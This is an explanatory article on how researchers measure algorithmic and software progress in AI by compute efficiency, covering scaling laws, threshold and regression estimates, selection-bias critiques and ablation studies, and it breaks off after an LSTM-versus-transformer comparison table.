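# Measuring AI progress by compute efficiency: past rates and the limits of the method

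## Training compute and what it means for a capability curve to shift

Compute efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of calculation used to train a machine learning model. It has risen steeply for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers can now match the test results of a model from a few years ago with a small fraction of the calculation. Anson Ho, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, calls this "software progress", meaning any reduction in the training calculation needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. The narrower term "algorithmic improvement" covers only changes in a model's design or training method.

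To measure software progress, researchers plot performance against training compute and measure how far the curve has shifted over time. In an early example from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. Forecasters want such a number to help estimate when a given capability will become affordable to build. Companies want it because each efficiency gain lets them train a stronger model on the same budget, and governments want it to help judge how soon a dangerous capability will spread from the richest developers to everyone else.

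### Training compute

A language model contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds the model text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication.

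Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a short formula for it. Running one token through a model with N parameters takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text

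C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts Gopher's actual figure at 5.76 × 10²³, so the formula's estimate is about an eighth too low. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as those that grow with the length of the passage the model reads at once. An error of that size hardly matters when the question is whether efficiency has improved threefold or thirtyfold.

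Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of their cost. A cheaper chip makes a training run less expensive but doesn't change its compute. Some authors plot money on the horizontal axis instead, so their curves shift with chip prices as well as with software.

### Loss and the scaling law

The usual measure of performance during training is the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average over many positions, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model with a loss of 2.0 predicts about as well, on average, as one that spreads its probability evenly over seven tokens, including the correct one (e² is roughly 7.4).

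The loss cannot fall to zero because text is not fully predictable. Most sentences could reasonably continue in several ways, and even a perfect predictor could not know which one the writer chose. The loss that would remain for such a predictor is the irreducible loss, written E. Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of real models and finding the level where the curve would flatten. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit put it at 1.69. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) collects other fits, with values up to about 2.0. The value depends on the texts used.

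A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as training grows. The simplest version is

L = E + A × C^(−a),

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to data. The second term is the reducible part of the loss, the part that more compute can still remove. Subtract E from both sides, take logarithms, and the relation becomes log(L − E) = log A − a × log C. On a chart with logarithmic axes that is a straight line with slope −a.

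The exponent a is small. Gundlach and colleagues measured it at 0.093 for a modern transformer, the design current language models use. With a rounded to 0.1, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the compute. Efficiency gains matter so much in large part because a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

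The formula can use compute alone only if developers divide it well between model size and training data. The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a loss formula that adds two penalties to the floor, one for having too few parameters (N) and one for having too few training tokens (D). The first shrank as N^(−0.34) and the second as D^(−0.28). For each amount of compute, one split minimises their sum. With that split, both penalties shrink as the same power of compute, 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15, so the two-penalty formula reduces to the simple one above.

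The best split of training compute between model size and data is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Such a model has a higher loss than the best split would have achieved with the same training compute.

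A capability curve is the relation between training compute and performance for one fixed way of building and training models. If performance is measured by loss, a scaling law with fitted constants is a capability curve. A new design or a better dataset can change the constants and so produce a new curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models because different experimental conditions produce different slopes. A curve is therefore well supported only within the range of compute already used to train models.

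### Two readings of one improvement

When a better method shifts the capability curve, we can measure the shift horizontally, by how much less compute the new method needs to reach the same performance, or vertically, by how much better the new model performs with the same compute.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) plots performance against money spent. It calls the curve's shift the access effect when read horizontally and the performance effect when read vertically. The access effect lets developers with small budgets reach a level of performance they couldn't afford before, while the performance effect lets those with the largest budgets reach levels nobody had reached before.

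In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, gives an example of a twofold improvement in efficiency. It would let a developer solve 40% of a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. These figures read the shift horizontally, as the same capability for less money. In practice, he writes, companies spend as much or more and put the whole saving into a smarter model, which corresponds to the vertical reading.

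The slope of the curve converts between the two readings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a capability scale on which a model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of its training compute. If tenfold more compute adds 10 points on such a scale, a new method that adds 5 points at every budget is equivalent to half of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic axis, or about 3.2 times more compute. If tenfold more compute added only 5 points, the same 5-point improvement would be equivalent to 10 times more compute. A given rise in performance therefore corresponds to a larger compute saving when the curve is flatter, and the accuracy of the estimated saving depends on how accurately the slope is estimated.

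### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The horizontal reading has a standard name, compute-equivalent gain. It comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who wanted a common currency for improvements that different researchers had tested on different benchmarks. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
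2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the result of step 2.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If C′ is five times C, the gain is 5. The older method, without the improvement, is the reference method. The gain depends on which methods are compared and how performance is measured, so a technique that teaches a model to use a calculator may have a huge gain on arithmetic and none on translation.

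Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), whereas earlier work had mostly reported a single multiplier. The old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with C/f(C).

Effective compute expresses the same comparison as a property of one model. It is the training compute that a stated reference method would need to match the model on a stated measure. Epoch AI describes it as the increase in scale needed to match the model's performance "absent innovation". The usual calculation multiplies the compute used to train the model by the compute-equivalent gain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates it from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in C ≈ 6ND. An improvement that makes each parameter as effective as two and each token as effective as one and a half triples effective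 compute.

The efficiency gain is sometimes undefined. If the reference method levels off before it reaches the newer model's performance, no amount of compute would be enough to match it.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented, though the constants are of a realistic size. An old method follows

L = 1.8 + 100 × C^(−0.1).

Training with the old method on 10²² FLOP gives a reducible loss of 0.631 and a total loss of 2.431. Suppose a new method has the same floor and exponent but lowers the constant from 100 to 89.6. On logarithmic axes, with the floor subtracted, the two methods form parallel lines. The new method reaches a loss of 2.431 with only 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the compute. With the full 10²² FLOP it reaches 2.365, which the old method would need 3 × 10²² FLOP to match. The gain is a factor of 3 in both comparisons and at every other compute budget. A model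 trained by the new method on 10²² FLOP therefore has an effective compute of 3 × 10²² FLOP.

Next, tilt the curve. A different new method follows

L = 1.8 + 309 × C^(−0.125).

It has a steeper exponent and a constant chosen so that the gain is again 3 when the old method uses 10²² FLOP. The table compares the three methods. Each gain is the old method's compute divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss.

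| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, parallel method | Loss, tilted method | Gain, parallel method | Gain, tilted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.800 | 2.696 | 2.778 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 2.431 | 2.365 | 2.350 | 3 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.198 | 2.157 | 2.109 | 3 | 7.5 |

The parallel method's advantage in loss shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04 as compute budgets grow, yet throughout that range it needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss. Judged only by the vertical gap in loss, the improvement would seem to be fading.

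The tilted method's gain depends on how much compute is used. An experimenter working at 10²⁰ FLOP would report a gain of 1.2 and might well drop the idea, while one working at 10²⁴ FLOP would report 7.5. Below about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new method is worse than the old one. A developer who moved from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP without changing either method would see the measured gain rise from 3 to 7.5. An improvement of this kind is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues report a real case in the move from the LSTM, an older design, to transformers.

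When the curves are not parallel, the measured gain also depends on which method's performance is the starting point. The table starts from the old method's loss, as Gundlach and colleagues do, while Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's performance. At 10²² FLOP the tilted method reaches a loss of 2.350, and the old method would need 3.9 × 10²² FLOP to match it, so Davidson and colleagues' procedure gives a gain of 3.9 rather than 3.

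Effective compute has the same problem. If a model is trained with the tilted method on 10²⁴ FLOP, multiplying by the gain of 3 found at 10²² FLOP gives an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But effective compute is defined as the compute the old method would need to match the model, which is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times as much.

### Yearly factors and halving times

A rate of progress of "three times a year" means that the compute needed for a fixed performance falls to a third of its value each year. The same rate can be given as a halving time, the number of months the requirement takes to fall by half. A yearly factor of g corresponds to a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so a factor of 3 gives about 7.6 months. Conversely, a halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a halving time of roughly 8 months, which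 gives 2^1.5, or about 2.83 times a year. Some researchers instead report a doubling time for effective compute, which is the same number of months.

When two sources of progress combine, their rates of halving add, rather than their halving times. If better use of parameters alone would halve the compute requirement every 24 months, and better use of data alone would halve it every 12, the two together halve it every 8, because one twenty-fourth and one twelfth of a halving per month add up to one eighth. Yearly improvement factors multiply, so a developer whose methods improve threefold in a year, and who also trains with four times as much compute, has raised effective compute twelvefold, provided that the gain from better methods is the same at both compute budgets.

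## Estimating software progress from published models

The most direct way to measure software progress would be to train models with old methods at today's scale and see how far they fall short of current models. Each run would cost about as much as training a leading model, so most estimates use results that developers have already published. An analyst needs each model's release date, training compute and performance.

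Two methods estimate a yearly rate of progress from a list of published models. The threshold method fixes a level of performance and tracks the model that reaches it with the least compute. The statistical method fits one formula to models at all levels of performance, with separate terms for scale and time. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls these methods "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics", and warns against trusting the exact numbers from either.

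### The threshold method

The threshold method takes four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score that some early model reached.
2. Find later models that reached the same score, and the training compute each one needed.
3. Keep only the record holders, the models that needed less compute than any model before them.
4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the halving time.

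In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown used this method to calculate the 44-fold gain. Their threshold was AlexNet's score of 79.1% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. Later developers had trained their models to much higher scores, so Hernandez and Brown retrained those designs from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. They estimated that the compute required halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year.

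The counts also show whether a gain came from fewer passes through the photographs or fewer operations per pass. GoogLeNet, a 2014 design, needed an eleventh as many passes as AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations, so it needed 4.3 times fewer operations in total. EfficientNet, the record holder in 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each took half as many operations.

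Small choices in how models were trained changed the measured gain. Training usually adjusts a model's parameters in smaller and smaller steps. When Hernandez and Brown made that decline smoother, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, although final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold. Over seven years, that difference lengthens the halving time by less than two months. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, a halving time of six months.

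The method also measures savings only after some model has reached the threshold, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods, which might have needed enormous compute to match its score. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought the 44-fold figure understated progress in image recognition. They also made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs of any kind had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency at AlexNet's level had improved 25-fold, so they multiplied the two to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase. This applies a gain from one modest image task to game-playing and language systems trained at a much larger scale, and they described the estimate as more speculative than the rest of their work.

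In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated the halving time at five levels of ImageNet accuracy and showed how much it depends on the level chosen. Accuracy this time counts only a model's single best guess. AlexNet scores about 63% by that measure, and the best models of 2021 scored about 87% without extra training data. The last column converts each halving time into a yearly factor.

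| Accuracy threshold | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

An early design can reach an easy threshold with a moderate amount of extra compute, so later designs save little. Near the best current score, an early design might need a practically unlimited amount, so almost any new model that reaches that score appears to save an enormous amount of compute. Nobody's compute requirements actually fell 250,000-fold in a year, and a rate measured at a threshold that close to the frontier doesn't show how fast progress is at other levels.

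The threshold explains only part of the disagreement. At 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is still half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The two studies also used different data. Erdil and Besiroglu used developers' original published results and excluded re-implementations like those Hernandez and Brown used, because they considered the reported performance unreliable.

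Language models show the same sensitivity. For a threshold check in their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues grouped models whose loss fell within a band around that of a well-known model, since few models have exactly the same loss. The compute needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, halved every 5.9 months. It halved every 6.9 months for Gopher's level and every 14.9 months for that of Megatron-LM, another 2019 model. The bands for GPT-2 (a loss of 2.79 to 2.93) and Megatron-LM (2.87 to 3.06) overlap, yet the compute needed fell by a factor of 4.1 a year for GPT-2's level and 1.7 for Megatron-LM's.

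When each line has only a handful of models, one unusual pair can determine the slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pair were a trend, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, every year. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho treats such cases as outliers and uses the median over many thresholds. Estimates can still be very high. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for language models released between 2023 and 2025.

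### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Erdil and Besiroglu addressed the threshold problem by fitting a formula to all the models at once. The formula relates ImageNet accuracy to compute, data and year of publication. They found that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues then applied the approach to language models, and their estimate became the standard reference in the field.

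Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with its separate penalties for too few parameters (N) and too few training tokens (D), and let both penalties shrink with the calendar:

L = E + A × N^(−α) × e^(−rt) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−st).

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, α and β are the scaling exponents, and r and s are the yearly rates at which the parameter and data penalties shrink when N and D stay the same. A parameter penalty that shrinks at rate r has the same effect as a model that grows at rate r/α, and a data penalty that shrinks at rate s has the same effect as a training set that grows at rate s/β. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(r/α + s/β) a year.

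Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models and kept about 231 that had all the necessary information. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their losses come from three standard test sets, one of newspaper text and two of Wikipedia articles. To choose among about 90 versions of the formula, they repeatedly fitted each version to all the models but one and checked how well it predicted the loss of the one left out. Their preferred version lets A and B differ between test sets and drops the floor E, because their data were too noisy to estimate it well.

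For data, the fit gave β = 0.040 and s = 0.036, so effective data grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.90 a year. For parameters it gave α = 0.068 and r = 0.004, a rate of only 0.06. The sum is 0.96, which corresponds to growth of about 2.6 times a year and a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data, and the median halving time was 8.4 months, or growth of 2.7 times a year. Later authors usually round this to 3 times a year.

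The estimate of total progress is more reliable than the estimate of how it divides between r and s. Neither r nor s differs significantly from zero on its own, but one tended to rise when the other fell across the resamples, so their combined effect on compute stayed positive in most of them. The fit is therefore only weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from better use of data.

The first version of the paper gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for this estimate, while the conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. According to Ho's essay, the wider interval comes from updated data, so it supersedes the other. The essay expresses it as 1.5 to 64 times a year but labels it a 95% interval. Even on the newer data, the fit is compatible with both slow and extremely fast progress.

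Small yearly factors compound into very large totals. At the estimated rate, software progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute, while training compute itself grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and noted that no comparison within their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

### Software progress as a residual

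Both methods measure software progress indirectly. The threshold method compares how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance, and attributes the difference to software. The statistical method estimates how much of the fall in loss came from larger models and more data, and attributes the rest to the passage of time.

Economists measure productivity in much the same way. They work out how much of a country's growth came from more machinery and labour, and call the rest total factor productivity growth, or the Solow residual. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2000), Hulten calls it "a measure of our ignorance", with ample room for measurement error. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali applied this method to professional work done with language models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their fields, either unaided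 or with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time they took by 8%. Merali attributed 56% of the improvement to larger training compute and treated the remaining 44% as algorithmic progress.

Software progress is measured as the gain left over after accounting for compute, so any error in the compute estimate carries over into it. If an analyst credits a new model with half the compute it really used, its measured software gain doubles. An error of the same proportion in every model would not affect the yearly rate, but an error that grows over time would. If analysts counted all the compute in one year but only half of it three years later, a true rate of 3 times a year would appear as 3.8 times. This is a real risk, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain.

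The remainder can also include the effects of changes in how developers test their models. Newer models often process longer passages at once, and the extra context makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues (2024) roughly calculated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages may be 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all the algorithmic progress they estimated. Part of the reduction from longer passages is a real improvement, because new methods made them practical, but part may only reflect an easier test.

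An error in the scaling exponent distorts the estimate more. Suppose that each year the reducible loss of leading models falls by 22% and their training compute grows fourfold. The table shows the software progress an analyst would infer under three assumed values of the exponent a in the simple scaling law.

| Assumed exponent a | Yearly growth in effective compute | Inferred software progress per year |
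|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 22 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.10 | 12 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.12 | 7.9 times | 2.0 times |

If the exponent is low, the fourfold growth in compute explains little of the fall in loss, so more of the fall is attributed to software. Each bit of that remainder is also equivalent to more compute, because the curve is flatter. A 20% error in the exponent is enough to change a rate of 3 to 2 or 5.6.

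All three rows describe the trend equally well. If every model lay exactly on it, with compute growing fourfold each year, no statistical method could distinguish them. Ho and colleagues list among their limitations that developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the two hard to separate. Any information that distinguishes the rows comes from models off the trend, such as a small model and a large one released in the same year. If the two differ only in size, the gap between their losses gives the exponent, but this is seldom true of models from different developers.

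### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

In Ho and colleagues' formula, all developers in the same year have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that some developers have better methods than others, and that developers learn how good their methods are, for instance from small experiments, before deciding how much compute to use. Differences in software would then partly cause the differences in scale between models of the same year.

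To see the effect, Whitfill simplified the formula by leaving out the floor and the penalty for too few parameters. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − s × t − β × ε,

where ε is how much better or worse a developer's use of data is than the trend for that year. The analyst cannot observe ε and fits the formula without it. If ε tends to rise or fall with the size of the training set D, the fit credits its effect to D.

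If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes the effects of both to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of software progress, s/β, is too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill proved this under three mild assumptions (training sets grew over time, more data lowers the loss, and software improved) and a technical limit on how negative the relationship between data and software quality can be.

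The estimate could plausibly be too low or too high. A company with a large, well-run data operation may also be good at algorithms, which would make the true rate higher than the estimate. But a company with better algorithms may need less data, which would make the true rate lower. In Whitfill's hypothetical example, Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat its competitor xAI with a modest training set. If Anthropic cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to train on more data.

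Whitfill then simulated the effect with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set the true rate of progress in using data to 45% a year and ran the fit 1,000 times for each degree of correlation between software quality and data. The fitted rate averaged 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These are logarithmic rates, so a true yearly factor of 1.57 appeared as 1.18 or 2.53. The higher rate is close to the 90% that Ho and colleagues found for data, so a true rate half that size could have produced their result. Whitfill cautioned that the magnitudes depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

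### The factor of nine

Whitfill's one piece of evidence about the size and direction of the bias came from experiments in which researchers train many models with the same algorithms, so developers' choices cannot distort β. He put β at about 0.37 in these experiments, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is s/β, so a fitted β that is nine times too small would make the estimated rate nine times too large.

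The division applies to the logarithmic rate. For 3 times a year, that rate is ln 3, or about 1.10. A ninth of it is 0.122, which corresponds to e^0.122, or about 1.13 times a year. Software progress would then cut compute requirements by only about 11% a year, and they would take at least five and a half years to halve instead of under eight months. Gundlach and colleagues describe Whitfill's correction as roughly an order of magnitude. That is right for the logarithmic rate, but cumulative progress from 2014 to 2023 would shrink far more, from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

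The factor depends on which experiment the exponent comes from. The value of 0.37 comes from a later reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' results. Their published fit gave an exponent of 0.28 for data, which would make the factor seven and reduce a rate of 3 times a year to 1.17 times a year.

Ho and colleagues noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In most of that range, Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and the older one by Kaplan and colleagues have similar slopes, although their exponents differ greatly. The two laws differ clearly only at smaller and larger scales. Ho and colleagues argued that data from the middle range cannot be used to determine which exponents are right, and their own fit happened to land near Kaplan and colleagues' values.

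The missing floor is another possible cause. The experimental exponent describes how the loss above the floor shrinks. In a formula with no floor, the exponent describes the total loss, which falls by a much smaller proportion. The old method in the earlier example has a true compute exponent of 0.1, and its loss drops from 2.431 to 2.198 when compute rises a hundredfold. Without a floor, the same drop implies an exponent of 0.022. This error would not bias the rate of progress much, because it shrinks s and β by about the same proportion and the rate depends on their ratio. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because versions of their formula with a floor produced very similar exponents. That check is not decisive, since their data also could not locate the floor precisely.

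Whitfill's own equations suggest that selection bias cannot explain the whole mismatch. In his simplified model, the bias changes how much of the yearly fall in loss is attributed to data and how much to time, but not the total. If ln D grows by g a year, the total fall is 0.04 × g + 0.036 by Ho and colleagues' estimates. If the true β is 0.37, growth in data alone would account for a fall of 0.37 × g, which exceeds the total once g is above 0.11, or about 12% growth a year. Training sets for leading models grew much faster than that. If selection bias explained all of the difference between 0.37 and 0.04, software would therefore have to have become worse over time.

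Even a much smaller bias would matter. With training sets growing by 65% a year, a true exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.04 would cut the data-side rate from 0.90 to 0.43. Whitfill offered the factor of nine as a first-pass figure and wrote that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho, whose paper Whitfill was criticizing, called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI. The critique is a good reason to doubt the estimate of 3 times a year, but a much weaker reason to replace it with 1.13.

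### Measuring the slope within model families

Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign compute or algorithms. Published models allow a partial substitute, because developers often release several sizes of model built with the same algorithms and data. Comparing models within such a family shows the effect of compute without any change in software.

Ho and colleagues used this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. To measure capability over several years, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, choosing the numbers that best predict the observed scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch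 AI maintains a rescaled version of that scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They then assumed that a model's capability S depends on its training compute C as

S = k × ln C + b,

where k is the benefit from more compute and b the quality of the software. The estimate has two steps. Within each family, b is the same for all the models, so the slope of S against ln C gives k. With k known, they calculated b for every other model and measured how fast it rose among the most capable models of their time. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

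Only three model families had enough data, all of them from Meta with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. The table shows the result using each family's k separately. The last column is based on the models with the highest b at each point in time, rather than the most capable ones.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly gain, best software (95% interval) |
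|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |

This method avoids Whitfill's bias in the slope and allows developers in the same year to have software of different quality. The estimate is still a residual, though, and k affects it twice. With a smaller k, compute explains less of the rise in capability, so Δb is larger, and dividing Δb by the smaller k raises the estimate further. This is why lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimate fivefold. The intervals in the table reflect the scatter of b over time but don't include uncertainty in each family's k, although four models is a small sample for estimating a slope.

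Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which is far above earlier central estimates, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the most capable models show gains of 4 to 5 times a year, somewhat faster than the 2024 estimate but well inside its wide interval. This agreement modestly supports a rate of several times a year, because the two studies measure performance and separate compute from software differently.

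Both studies assume that the capability curves of older and newer methods are parallel, so that the gain is the same at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues considered this assumption the most important weakness of their benchmark-based estimate and had too little data to test it. If newer methods also make the curve steeper, part of the gain that these studies attribute to the passage of time came from larger training runs.

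## Improvements whose value grows with the size of the training run

Testing whether the capability curves of old and new methods are parallel requires training both kinds of model at several sizes and comparing the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using models so small that the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. They wanted to find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Most of the progress they could account for came from two changes, both of which bring larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

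### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much worse the model becomes. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and trained it on web text, using 20 tokens per parameter. For each replacement, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

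| Newer choice | Older choice | What the part does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each operation | Normalisation after it | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD | Turns prediction errors into parameter adjustments | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Applies a non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17 |
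| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | A simpler formula for normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Older schedules | Lowers the learning rate during training | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their separate gains suggest. Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reversing four of the changes at once (the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule), which produced a "Retro Transformer" close to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured figure was 1.33. Compared with an LSTM, the predicted figure was 21.7 and the measured figure was 7.9. A likely reason is that the parts of a modern model work better together, so putting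 one old part into a modern model reduces efficiency more than the same part did in the old design.

The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. By the second method, the combined effect of the four changes to the transformer is fairly close to the product of their separate effects.

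Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from published work: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 for better training data, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these factors and the 7.9 together gives a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues' total is 290 times as large.

### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

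An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of earlier tokens. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on every earlier token in the passage. To see how the performance gap between them changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the formula A × C^(−a), where C is compute, to the best results at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

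| Design | A | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times more compute with a modern transformer (scaling exponent 0.093) and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM (0.067).

The two curves give the compute-equivalent gain at any scale. Let C be the compute used to train an LSTM and T the compute a modern transformer needs to reach the same loss. Then

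39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 86.2 × T^(−0.093).

Solving for T gives

T = (86.2 / 39.7)^(1/0.093) × C^(0.067/0.093) ≈ 4,200 × C^0.72,

and the gain is

f(C) = C / T ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200.

Ten times more LSTM compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The exponent 0.28 is 1 minus the ratio of the two scaling exponents. If the two scaling exponents were equal, this exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

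| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
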